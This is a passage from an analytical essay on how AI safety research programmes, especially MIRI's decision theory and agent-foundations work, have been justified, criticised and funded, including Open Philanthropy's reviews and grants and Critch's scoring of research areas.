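A commenter noticed that most of Dai's purposes could apply to many other kinds of research. Only the one about flawed decision procedures was specific to AI safety. The commenter asked whether Dai had considered other ways to achieve the rest before choosing decision theory, since AI safety already had philosophically interesting open problems whose solutions would be directly useful. The commenter was also dissatisfied with much of the discussion of the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings disappear when other scientists repeat the experiments, and asked whether they should write up those thoughts on the grounds that this would help AI safety.

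Dai replied that he wanted only to explain why decision theory still interested him. He had not meant to argue for more of it relative to other research, because that would require a comparison he hadn't made. He had not considered the alternatives beforehand, but had since done so and added some of them to his own research. He also said the commenter should write up their thoughts on the replication crisis if they were relevant enough, even indirectly.

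This answer is consistent, because Dai was claiming that decision theory is worthwhile, and a person can claim that about several kinds of research at once. It is a good reply to someone who suspects that decision theory has no point. But a student choosing between decision theory and a machine learning project already believes that both have a point, and needs to know why she should choose decision theory.

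In his reply, Dai did compare decision theory with one other philosophical problem that matters for AI, how to tell whether a physical system is having a good or bad experience. He thought decision theory was more tractable because a successful theory has to solve many problems at once, which makes progress easier to see. For example, a theory that handles the stranger's coin toss but fails when an agent plays against its own copy is clearly incomplete. Dai admitted that the lack of clear progress in recent years might count against decision theory. His comparison is still a better reason to choose the subject than most of his four purposes, because he names an alternative and explains why decision theory is easier. It doesn't help the student much, though, since her other option is machine learning.

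Dai's list also failed to satisfy a newcomer who asked on an online forum, *Why is research into decision theories relevant to alignment?* A reply quoted most of the list and Rob Bensinger's explanation that the puzzles reveal gaps in people's understanding of good reasoning. The newcomer thought this made things only slightly clearer and suspected there was "more to the story".

Two other people then tried to defend the programme. One said that the procedure an AI uses to choose its actions obviously matters for alignment, but that philosophers discuss such procedures in terms that have little connection with most AI research. This person added that not all alignment researchers think the philosophers' arguments are very relevant. The other said that advanced AI systems will probably make decisions in highly effective ways, because effectiveness helps with almost any goal. Researchers can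 therefore start to think about how such systems will reason before anyone has built one, by studying which ways of deciding are highly effective.

That last answer is more specific than most of Dai's list. It includes both a useful result, a forecast of how future AI systems will make decisions, and a reason why decision theory in particular might provide it. The argument was stronger when no capable AI existed. Researchers can now test how present systems handle decision problems, so the argument depends on theory helping with systems that are still some way off.

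### Decision theory or solid-state physics?

Critics had been asking "why this?" for years before Dai wrote his list. In 2010, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, a critic using the name multifoliaterose published *Friendly AI Research and Taskification* on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI safety. A "Friendly" AI would be safe and good for humanity. To "taskify" a problem is to break it into steps that somebody could start on. The critic could imagine how researchers might break down the work of building AGI, but had no idea how they would begin to make such a system recognise humans as special, let alone treat them well.

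One reader proposed a plan that started with decision theory. Researchers would first work out what information specifies a decision problem, and how an agent solving the problem organises that information. They would then learn to extract the information from particular agents. Extracting it from humans would define the problem that humans are trying to solve. Finally, researchers would design an algorithm good enough to continue solving that problem.

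The critic doubted that the later steps were feasible, and pointed out that one could tell a similar story about any basic science. Solid-state physics, for example, might lead to technologies that meet people's needs cheaply, which would reduce political unrest. Armies would then be more likely to take precautions with AI, and this would delay a disaster until somebody thought of a better approach. The critic asked why, if that story is not a good reason to fund solid-state physics for the sake of AI safety, decision theory should have a higher priority than other basic research.

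A defender could answer by comparing the two stories step by step. Suppose every step has a 50% chance of working. The plan that starts with decision theory has three steps, so it has a 12.5% chance of success. The physics story has five (useful technology, calmer politics, more careful armies, a long enough delay and a better idea), so its chance is about 3%. These figures are invented, and a real comparison would also have to consider how much one more researcher would add to each field. Still, stories of the same form can differ greatly in strength, and nobody can compare them until their advocates say what the steps are.

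The critic also argued that if somebody broke the plan into clear steps, academics would probably become interested in the decision theory it needed and solve those problems without the institute's help. This replaceability problem seems to leave advocates with no good time to work on the decision theory, because they have little chance of success while the plan is vague and other people will take over once it is clear. Advocates can respond by working to make the plan clear. The critic later explained that the doubt did not extend to research on what a breakdown into tasks might look like.

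Another reader did compare Friendly AI with the critic's preferred alternative, whole-brain emulation, which means copying the brain of a trustworthy and highly intelligent person into a computer. The reader replied that research leading towards emulation already received a thousand to ten thousand times as much money, so an extra dollar would do more good in Friendly AI. The reader guessed that the world spent $1 million to $2 million a year on Friendly AI, while a single supercomputer that scientists used partly to simulate brains had cost $100 million.

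This argument addresses "why this?" but works only if the neglected research has some chance of success. Someone else in the discussion said that if importance were enough, praying to Zeus would look even better than developing Friendly AI.

The critic was not trying to stop anyone from studying decision theory. The critic wrote that people do much better work on subjects they love than on those they study out of duty, and that society benefits from having intellectuals with different interests. The critic also admitted to finding decision theory unattractive, which might have led the critic to underrate it.

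### Working from curiosity

MIRI's researchers have also defended the use of curiosity in their work. In 2018, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant published a series on embedded agents, which are part of the world they reason about. The series ends with *Embedded Curiosities*, which explains why the series presents the subject as a set of puzzles and mostly leaves out the long arguments about whether AI safety needs the answers.

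MIRI worried that developers would build very powerful systems while thinking about agency with the wrong basic concepts. People who look for a practical use in its research tend to connect each puzzle directly to some future accident instead. They might suppose, wrongly, that MIRI was afraid of an AI being "too Bayesian", or that it expected engineers to write AI systems in second-order logic.

The other reason was psychological. Someone who needs an answer for a practical purpose is tempted to rely on shaky premises to reach a firm conclusion, while someone who is curious is more willing to go back and check them. For example, a researcher who wants to prevent a catastrophe within five years may assume that an AI will have a fixed goal and build all her work on that assumption. Evidence against it would set her back years, but a colleague who simply wonders what a goal is would be pleased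 to find it.

Following curiosity is good advice about how to do research, but it doesn't help much in choosing a subject, since people can be just as curious about beetles as about existential risk. Curiosity can also distort research by drawing people towards elegant puzzles and away from important but tedious ones.

MIRI justified the work partly by curiosity, but mainly by arguing that AI developers were unlikely to find the right concepts just by trying to make their systems more capable. This is a prediction about developers, so it needs evidence about them. Since 2018, companies have built very capable systems without resolving the puzzles about embedded agents, which partly supports the prediction. But this does not show whether anyone must resolve those puzzles to make such systems safe.

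In August 2026, an early contributor to agent foundations defended the field on grounds of curiosity alone. A paper on cooperation between computer programs credits this person with its main result, which illustrates why the subject appeals to mathematicians. Two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. They can cooperate even though each program's choice depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it had a proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. Such a proof therefore exists, and both programs cooperate as long as they search for long enough.

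The contributor loved working on agent foundations but disliked overselling it. They saw little connection between the field and aligning the AI systems companies are now developing. They considered the field "only" an extremely enjoyable area of mathematics and philosophy, and left others to decide whether it deserved money or prestige.

This is an enthusiastic version of the merit claim, and it is hard to fault. It gives a mathematics department a reason to hire the contributor, but it doesn't give a funder who wants to reduce existential risk a reason to pay for the work. The contributor did not claim that it did.

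### The record of basic science

The contributor was responding to Richard Ngo, who had been sceptical of agent foundations for years but had begun working on it about two years earlier. Ngo now saw it as the only part of alignment research that consistently aimed at deep scientific progress. When another reader objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics, Ngo asked whether the reader would have said the same about physics before Newton, life before Darwin or mathematical thought before Turing. He thought that apparent messiness was weak evidence against a simple theory, because a subject that nobody understands looks messy even if it has one, but he accepted that some fields had not turned out to be simple.

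Other defenders of basic research point to similar successes. Alan Turing described an imaginary computing machine in 1936 to answer a question in logic, and his work became a foundation of computer science. James Clerk Maxwell's equations led to radio. Claude Shannon's theory of information, published in 1948, gives the limit on how much data any channel can carry.

But these examples are famous because they succeeded. The 2010 critic said of scientific speculation in general that people notice and remember successes more than failures. As a corrective, the critic suggested looking through a book of unsolved problems in number theory. Since ancient Greece, mathematicians had failed to settle one of them, whether there are infinitely many perfect numbers (numbers that equal the sum of their smaller divisors, such as 6).

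Histories of science can make ambitious research look far more successful than it is. Suppose 1,000 ambitious basic research programmes begin, 10 transform the world, and historians write about all 10 successes but only 5 of the 990 failures. Someone who learns about science from their books will think that two programmes in three succeed, when the real figure is one in a hundred.

A defender of the Singularity Institute used the atomic bomb in this way, writing that in 1939 nobody knew whether an atom could be split, and that six years later atomic weapons had killed a vast number of civilians. The critic looked up the history and found that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed hopes of atomic power as "moonshine", and that Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr had also been doubtful. This persuaded the critic to take experts' pessimism about new technology less seriously. Another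 reader observed that people in 1939 also didn't know how to teleport or travel back in time, and we still can't do either.

The defender was also mistaken about 1939. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had split uranium atoms at the end of 1938, so physicists already had an experimental result to build on and knew they had to find out whether a chain reaction could sustain itself. The famous theorists also had definite starting points. Turing was answering a precise question that the mathematician David Hilbert had asked, Maxwell had Michael Faraday's experiments, and Shannon worked for a telephone company's laboratory. An advocate who cites them should therefore show that agent foundations has good starting points too. It has some, since the problem of the two programs is as precise as Hilbert's question, but it is less clear that solving such problems leads towards safe AI.

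Basic science can also take a long time to become useful. Maxwell published his theory of electromagnetism in 1865, Heinrich Hertz detected radio waves in the late 1880s, and Guglielmo Marconi sent a signal across the Atlantic in 1901. A 36-year delay would be far too long for a safety programme whose staff expect AGI within about a decade.

Even successful science may not make humanity safer. Another participant in the 2026 discussion thought there was only about a 55% to 60% chance that the world was better off having any given major scientific advance earlier. This person doubted that atomic physics had clearly been good for humanity and had more confidence in practical experiments such as those that produced penicillin and better crops. Showing that theories have changed the world is therefore not enough to establish that a programme is worthwhile, because the change also has to be for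 the better.

### Steam engines and the theory of heat

The participants also argued about whether theory has to come before engineering. One cited the steam engine, which came long before thermodynamics, the general theory of heat and work. Early scientists needed working engines to measure, so it would make no sense to blame them for not finishing the theory first. On this view, AI researchers may also have to build systems before they can understand them.

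Another participant said this history was wrong. Thomas Savery's early engine drew on Denis Papin's research, and James Watt's much better one depended on the work of his friend Joseph Black. Black had discovered latent heat, the heat a substance absorbs or releases when it melts, boils or condenses without changing temperature. According to this participant, that discovery allowed Watt to invent the separate condenser, which saved fuel by cooling the steam outside the main cylinder.

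The two participants were talking about different kinds of theory. Thermodynamics came after steam engines, but research on heat came before some of them. The second participant agreed that thermodynamics had needed progress in engineering, and that Black and Papin were more experimenters than theorists in the modern sense. The history of the steam engine is therefore better evidence for doing scientific work early than for starting with abstract theory.

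Watt later denied that latent heat had suggested his improvements, but he credited Black with sharing useful knowledge and setting an example of how to reason and experiment. If Watt was right, Black's research helped him in the general way that Dai hoped decision theory would help people think about AI. But it would have been hard to predict this benefit, or to show that Watt would have learned less by studying some other subject with Black.

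### What a modest defence needs

Dai's point about flawed decision procedures comes close to a sound modest defence. A researcher who studies how agents should respond to threats, for example, should begin by naming a specific benefit: her work could help developers recognise an AI that other agents can easily extort. "Better understanding of rationality" would be too general, because too many other subjects offer it.

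She then needs to explain how her research could lead to that benefit. For example, her theory might describe the pattern of choices that makes an agent easy to extort, and a company's testers could look for that pattern before releasing a system. If she can't say who would use the result or how, her case is no better than the one for solid-state physics.

A researcher defending her programme should also say which alternatives she has compared it with. Suppose she studies threats between programs that can read each other's code. If few others study these, while economists already study threats between people, that is a reason to choose her project over another project on threats. If she hasn't compared it with interpretability or AI policy, she should say so.

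Finally, she should admit the limits of her claim, as Dai did. An AI that resists extortion could still be dangerous in many other ways, and her project may not be the best use of a funder's next dollar.

A defence this specific can turn out to be wrong. Testers might find that AI systems already resist threats, or that a simple change in training fixes the problem without any theory. The researcher would then have to find another benefit or give up the claim that her work makes AI safer, even if the mathematics was excellent.

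## How did a major funder weigh research it doubted?

In 2016, Open Philanthropy had to decide how much of MIRI's work to fund. Its staff took the danger of advanced AI seriously and had talked with MIRI for years, but they could not tell how good MIRI's research on highly reliable agent design (HRAD) was, or how much it mattered. Few people were qualified to judge it, because MIRI worked outside academia on problems that often fell between established fields. By 2020, Open Philanthropy had published its doubts in detail and granted MIRI more than $14 million.

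### The 2016 reviews

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. It asked MIRI to favour newer staff in the selection because it wanted to know what an extra researcher would add. MIRI sent five results, four on logical uncertainty and one on how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) shared the reviewing with seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result, on "logical induction", was still confidential, so Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the funder's programme officer for AI risk, heard it in person and reviewed it themselves. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its research would make AI safer.

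Most reviewers found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have produced. Reviewers disagreed about an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy. The funder thought the results as a whole were about what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years.

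Besides the merit of the work, the advisers considered its importance. They generally doubted that solving HRAD's problems would be crucial for AI safety, though some thought solutions would help but be hard to find. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

The funder gave MIRI $500,000. It could have given $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It gave anything at all partly because it doubted its own verdict. Of the advisers, Christiano had thought about these questions the longest, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. If the pessimists were wrong, the money could do a lot of good, since traditional funders were unlikely to support the work.

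Other reasons had little to do with whether HRAD would succeed. MIRI had been writing about the alignment problem since at least 2001, when very few others were. It brought new people into the field, and because it was unusually pessimistic about standard safety measures, it might notice problems that others would miss. Its senior staff had given a lot of time to the review, and the funder thought they deserved some payment.

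The size of the grant is therefore a poor guide to what the funder thought of HRAD. Its staff admitted that they could have defended any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one they felt would best signal their attitude. They expected to review the grant in two years, and to renew it they would probably need a clearer case for the research's relevance, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other good effect.

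### Soares answers the reviewers

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, accepted many of the criticisms and agreed that two of the papers were not very compelling on their own. One gave a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims while respecting logic, so that the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1. The other gave a method for learning from patterns. For example, someone who has seen many digits of π should think that a distant digit is as likely to be 5 as 3, even without a proof.

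The simplest ways of doing these two things were incompatible, which is what interested MIRI. Trying to reconcile them led to logical induction, which Soares considered much more interesting than either paper. He had warned the funder that the papers would probably not impress outside reviewers, estimating an 8% chance that one would seem good to them and a 20% chance that the other would.

Soares also tried to identify the disagreement behind the reviews. One reviewer expected real AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb, and so doubted they would face the logical problem Fallenstein and Kumar had studied. Soares agreed that the systems would reason this way, but replied that if the rules of thumb approximate a method that doesn't work, they probably won't work well either.

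Neither side expected the developers of the first smarter-than-human AI to have a principled understanding of how it reasons. Soares thought the two sides disagreed about how hard it would be to align the system without that understanding, and about how easily basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Even an expert could not settle either question by checking a proof.

These explanations worried a critic of MIRI. The funder had commissioned outside experts, and both Dewey and Christiano had worked with MIRI before, so the critic found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing. The critic thought the result was better explained by mediocre research than by a failure to understand that research, and said MIRI's account made it sound like "a mystical tradition".

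Soares replied that he had explained the work badly. Early on, Dewey had asked which specific failure an AI would show if its programmers didn't understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer, when he should have explained that MIRI mostly didn't choose its problems that way. When Dewey summarized what he had learned midway through the process, Soares discovered that they had misunderstood each other on many points. Soares's account is believable, but a funder can act only on a case that someone has explained.

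### The argument Dewey considered

Dewey published his own reasoning in 2017. He understood MIRI's leaders to believe that advanced AI would very probably cause a catastrophe without significant progress on HRAD, which is the essential claim. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for it. None persuaded them or seemed to capture MIRI's view well, so he used a simpler argument than the ones Rice and Manheim later collected:

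1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough.
2. Developers who have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes in its design.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to make the system catastrophically misaligned.
4. Developers therefore need such an account to avoid a catastrophe.

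Like the deconfusion argument, this one relies on the general value of understanding and doesn't predict any particular accident.

Soares called it a decent summary but wanted to change the third step. He was worried about early design choices that seem small but make the system extremely hard to align later. He did not think every small bug would be disastrous. His example was the C programming language, whose designers decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length. That decision has been a major source of security flaws ever since.

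He also thought a safety-conscious team would most likely fail harmlessly. It might never build AGI, or it might see that its system was misaligned and be unable to fix it. This makes the argument more plausible but leaves it incomplete, because a team that can see the problem can refuse to release the system. A catastrophe would then require a further event, such as a less careful company releasing a similar system.

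### Would the theory apply to real AI?

Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some mistakes in an AI's design would be catastrophic. But he gave only about a 25% chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI systems.

Dewey based this partly on precedent. HRAD researchers hoped to find axioms that completely describe some aspect of reasoning. AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, comes close to that, but Dewey could find no case of anyone using such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. He thought that if HRAD was going to help with advanced AI, some of its early results should already help with existing systems. Even a correct theory might require too much computation, or lose its useful properties when engineers approximated it.

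Soares thought AIXI was a poor test because it mostly combined ideas that AI researchers already used. He preferred the example of Bayesian probability, which helps people understand why some machine learning methods work.

A reader suggested comparing HRAD to temporal logic. Software in which several processes change the same data is hard to write, because the processes may interfere with each other or get stuck waiting. Temporal logic lets programmers state an exact requirement, such as "any process that requests this file will eventually get it", and check whether a design meets it. It doesn't help them design the interface or save memory. HRAD might similarly provide exact requirements for one part of an AI.

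This is a good answer to the complaint that no theory could describe a whole AI system. But programmers can use temporal logic because they know which parts of their software are processes and which are files. In 2017, nobody could identify a neural network's beliefs or goals with similar confidence.

### Other people's opinions as evidence

Dewey also noticed that HRAD had few strong advocates among AI researchers, even those he would have expected to like it. Because of this, and because he doubted whether the theory would apply, he estimated about a 20% chance that HRAD would significantly help people build aligned AI if it reached a high level of maturity and they did relatively little other alignment research.

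An invented example shows how much a lack of advocates should matter. Suppose that 60% of promising programmes outside academia have no prominent advocates, compared with 80% of unpromising ones. Someone who gives a programme a 25% chance of being promising should lower that to 20% after learning that it has no advocates. If promising programmes nearly always won advocates, the same discovery should lower the chance much further.

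Dewey considered whether researchers were ignoring HRAD for social reasons, since MIRI didn't write or work like an academic department. He doubted this was the whole explanation. Other topics MIRI had proposed, such as how to make an AI accept correction, had attracted well-known researchers. The reviewers had also described the HRAD papers accurately, which would have been less likely if they had dismissed the work out of prejudice.

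But Dewey did not treat unpopularity as decisive. MIRI's work on decision theory had won few advocates among philosophers, yet he still believed it was a significant advance, mainly because of conversations with a few philosophers who had studied it seriously. He knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who had studied HRAD and been impressed. A reader with four years' experience in machine learning thought Dewey still gave the field's opinion too much weight, because most AI researchers had never heard of the problems.

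MIRI's own staff were much more confident in HRAD. Dewey considered them thoughtful and dedicated, with a good record of thinking about risks from AI, and said it would be wrong to put the chance that their views were closer to the truth than his as low as 1%. Giving their views some chance of being right set a minimum for his own estimate that HRAD would help. For example, if he had given MIRI a 10% chance of being right, and HRAD a 70% chance of helping if MIRI was right, his overall estimate would have had to be at least 7%.

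The staff's confidence is weaker evidence than their record, because people seldom spend years on a programme they expect to fail. Their record was mainly that they recognised early that AI could be dangerous. This is a reason to listen to their ideas about solutions, but it does not show that they had found the right one.

### From 20% to 10%

Dewey then lowered his estimate to about 10% to account for what other researchers might achieve. His estimates imply that, out of 100 possible futures in which HRAD has reached maturity, it would make a significant difference in 20 if there were little other alignment research. In about 10 of those 20, the other research would make HRAD unnecessary.

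MIRI thought other research was very unlikely to make up for a lack of progress on HRAD, so its staff would have kept nearly all of the 20%. The halving therefore measures Dewey's disagreement with the essential claim. It also implies that HRAD would be most valuable if the other approaches turned out to have serious problems. Dewey's figure should then rise back towards 20%, even though alignment as a whole would look more difficult.

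His alternative, based largely on Christiano's writing, was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. An AI that reasoned this way could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people would endorse. Developers could also train the system to consult people when it was unsure or when an action might do great harm. Christiano argued that the system would not need to understand human values perfectly, since even a vague understanding is enough to know that the user would not approve of being killed.

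Dewey also expected that if developers lacked some crucial understanding, earlier, weaker systems would probably reveal at least part of the problem, but he acknowledged that some failures might appear only in very powerful systems.

He thought there was roughly a 75% chance that other research, especially this kind, was more promising than HRAD. That is different from a 75% chance that the other research would succeed. Someone who confused the two might multiply his 20% by the remaining 25% and get 5%, half his actual figure.

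The 10% chance also applies only if HRAD has already matured. Even if a very large programme had a 30% chance of maturing in time, its chance of making a significant difference would be only 3%.

### A rival with fewer critics

Wei Dai suspected that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's partly because fewer people had examined it. He estimated that MIRI's work had received at least ten times as much online discussion as Christiano's. Various people, including some at MIRI, had apparently looked at Christiano's ideas without publishing their criticisms. Each might have found one or two tolerable problems without knowing how many the others had found.

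Suppose two programmes each have ten serious flaws, and critics have found eight in one and two in the other. A funder who counts only known flaws will prefer the programme that critics have neglected. The funder could instead compare the number of flaws found per hour of criticism, but this unfairly penalises clearly stated proposals, because critics can find their flaws faster.

Christiano replied that he was already writing code and pseudocode for his approach, which made it much easier to criticise usefully. He also thought many of its problems would eventually appear in MIRI's approach. For instance, he expected theories of ideal learning to have reliability problems like those of machine learning. He argued that MIRI's aim of having an AI act on what people would want if they knew more had escaped some objections because it was too vague to attack. He concluded that researchers should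 concentrate on the difficulties both approaches shared.

Dewey accepted that Dai's point had some merit. But he found the arguments for Christiano's approach more solid, even though Christiano was almost the only person making them. He had also found it much easier to understand why Christiano thought the approach was promising.

Dai answered that arguments become harder to follow as people respond to critics. For example, a critic might ask how an AI whose human overseers forbid some powerful but dangerous technique will compete with AI systems whose owners don't care about safety. Supporters then have to add an explanation, which makes the case for their approach less simple. Dai also pointed out that during 2016 Christiano had come to see some parts of his approach as harder.

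Dai then noted that all four of the funder's technical advisers had backgrounds in machine learning or favoured an approach to alignment based on it. Two of them, Christiano and Amodei, worked at OpenAI. For its grant to OpenAI, the funder did not seem to have consulted comparable sceptics, such as HRAD researchers. Another commenter agreed that the OpenAI write-up reflected poorly on the funder but doubted that adding HRAD researchers was the answer, noting that Christiano had begun by pursuing MIRI's approach and knew it as well as anyone outside MIRI.

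I think Dai's objection is a good reason to doubt the comparison but not to reverse it. More criticism might have made Christiano's approach look worse than HRAD, or shown that its problems were solvable. The funder could have learned more by paying critics to examine Christiano's approach as closely as the reviewers had examined MIRI.

### Why 10% was not the answer

Dewey did not think his 10% estimate was enough to decide how much money HRAD should receive. The value of the next grant also depended on its effect on the rest of the field and on what other funders would do.

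He expected most of the benefit of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks. HRAD was less useful for this because it appealed to few AI researchers. But if HRAD did turn out to be important, other funders and researchers would probably have neglected it, so Open Philanthropy's support would make a real difference. MIRI could also expand as soon as it had more money, whereas other technical safety grants usually took a lot of staff time to arrange.

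Dewey concluded that somebody should fund enough HRAD work to keep learning whether it would apply to advanced AI, to let other researchers encounter it, and to make it reasonably likely that people would notice if it was more important than it seemed. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this, and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

This argument depends on how likely the funder is to find out that the programme is crucial, if it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five more years of HRAD research would cost $10 million and that there is a 10% chance the programme is crucial. If it is crucial and the funder finds out, the funder can expand the work and gain a benefit worth $500 million. The research pays for itself only if the chance of finding out is above 20%, since 10% × 20% × $500 million is $10 million.

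Dewey's remarks suggest that finding out would be hard. Much of his 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the systems of 2017, and he did not know how to get much evidence about HRAD's usefulness in that case. If advanced AI turned out to be similar to those systems, he suggested testing whether HRAD helped researchers understand how a system like AlphaGo might fail. AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human Go players, had to estimate the results of calculations it had no time to finish, which is a form of logical uncertainty.

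One reader doubted that Dewey had worked out the right size for MIRI, and asked whether he would have said the same if it had been half or twice as big. The reader would want every available person working on a topic that had a 10% chance of being instrumental in preventing an existential catastrophe. That goes too far if those people could do more good elsewhere, but Dewey had not shown that the benefit of learning about HRAD would stop growing at MIRI's current size.

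### The later grants

Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy increased its support for MIRI despite its doubts, granting it $3.75 million over three years with the intention of covering about half of its annual budget. It gave two main reasons. First, it had made other grants in AI safety by then, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like such a strong endorsement. Second, it had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom others in the field considered outstanding. It had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research.

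The funder was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it now had more confidence that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". The new review was mainly evidence of the research's merit. It could also affect the funder's view of the research's importance, because Dewey had treated the lack of admirers like this reviewer as a reason for doubt. However, one enthusiast is weaker evidence if a funder has asked many people than if it has asked a few.

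| Date of grant | Amount | Period | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Uncertainty about the reviews, MIRI's past contributions and unusual perspective |
| October 2017 | $3.75 million | Three years | An outstanding researcher's review, less worry about signalling |
| February 2019 | $2.65 million | Two years | Much the same pros and cons, with the amount set by a committee |
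| February 2020 | $7.70 million | Two years | Much the same pros and cons, with the amount set by a committee |

Open Philanthropy made the 2019 grant in addition to the 2017 one. With the 2020 grant, MIRI expected to receive $4.38 million a year from the funder for two years, about 60% of its predicted budget and nearly nine times the 2016 figure. The published reasons for and against the research had hardly changed.

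Open Philanthropy had changed how it chose the amount. *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that staff and outside advisers each voted on how to divide a fixed budget among several organisations, and that the funder averaged their votes. The funder admitted that it was very uncertain about the right amounts, and that other donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated these organisations. Averaging makes a grant less dependent on one person's opinion but harder to explain, since the members may have voted for different reasons.

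These grants were for general support, and by 2017 MIRI had moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy research, so the increases don't show that the funder had come to think more highly of HRAD. Richard Ngo has since criticised the funder for giving too little to the people who first recognised the danger.

### How the forecasts look now

Dewey thought that if advanced AI arrived soon, it would probably resemble the machine learning of 2017, and today's most capable systems are large neural networks. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes exponential growth in their abilities and notes that people have begun using AI to speed up AI research. The advisers' 2016 condition, that deep learning would lead to transformative AI within 20 years, now looks likely to be met well before 2036.

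This should lower Dewey's estimate of the chance that HRAD would apply. Suppose that in 2017 he saw a 40% chance that advanced AI would be very different from existing systems, and gave HRAD a 40% chance of applying if it was and a 15% chance if it wasn't. His overall estimate would be 25%. If he then learned that advanced AI would resemble existing systems, he should lower that estimate to 15%.

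Nobody can say whether his 10% estimate was right, because it was about what HRAD would do once mature, and HRAD has not matured. MIRI's leaders later lost hope that it would produce significant results in time.

Dewey's preference for learning from people looks better, though developers have followed it only in part. Companies train language models on human writing and then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. But they also reward models for correct answers, however the models reached them. Dewey's main safety argument depended on people endorsing the individual steps, so it does not fully apply to these models.

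Windows on Theory reports that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Its "fake graphs" illustrate the writer's intuitions, so they are weak evidence of a trend. Another forum post from 2026, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, argues that some earlier worries do not apply to language models. It estimates that alignment is perhaps 10% to 20% complete and probably not on course to be finished in time. If so, the approach Dewey favoured has made progress, but it is too early to say it has made HRAD unnecessary.

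Dewey's comparison also left out the harm that safety research might do by making AI more powerful. In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that alignment researchers who took a practical approach played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade. If he is right, Dewey should have subtracted that harm from the benefits of the practical research he preferred, and any similar harm from the benefits of HRAD.

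## Can research areas be ranked by their relevance to existential risk?

Dewey compared one research programme with one rival, but a doctoral student choosing a subject has dozens of options. Several people have tried to assess long lists of such options.

In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger sorted twenty-nine research directions by the number of people and AI systems each involves. Research on learning a person's preferences, for instance, usually concerns one person and one system, while other directions concern how several institutions could share control of a system. They drew on very different parts of AI research to avoid missing important ways the technology might develop, and they expected researchers to pursue many of the directions for reasons unrelated to human survival.

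ARCHES does not argue that the catastrophes it describes are likely. Critch explained why in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). He didn't want to divide readers over the size of the risk, and was happy for them to read on whether they put it at 30%, 1% or far lower. ARCHES is a good source of ideas, but it gives readers no reason to choose one of its 29 research directions over the others.

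### Critch's three scores

Five months later, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) gave ten existing areas separate scores for helpfulness, educational value and neglect. He called the scores "entirely subjective" and said he had hardly deferred to other researchers.

Helpfulness depends on what contributions to an area are likely to lead to in practice, and whether that would help humanity survive. Critch assumed that anyone might use the results, including people with no interest in safety. Educational value is how much more effective a researcher who cares about existential risk would become by studying the area or working in it. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thought the world needed, so a crowded field can still be neglected. (The neglectedness framework usually counts the people or money already there.)

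| Area | What its researchers study | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | How an AI can learn what people want | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | How an AI can stay reliable when circumstances change | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | How ideal agents reason and decide | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
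| Fairness | How to make an AI's decisions fair | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | How algorithms can help groups make decisions | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | How to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | How to hold people and institutions responsible for what AI does | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Critch, who had worked on agent foundations himself, gave it a low score for helpfulness but did not think it useless. He expected people to hand control to AI systems, and AI systems to make important decisions, at least a million times. To be even 55% sure that a million such events will all be safe, we need to be about 99.99994% sure of each one. That confidence requires a very good understanding of agents and decisions. But the same understanding could help advertisers manipulate the public, or help somebody build a powerful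 decision-maker that threatens humanity. Critch therefore thought that research aimed at real ethical problems could be extremely helpful, but that an arbitrary contribution might not be.

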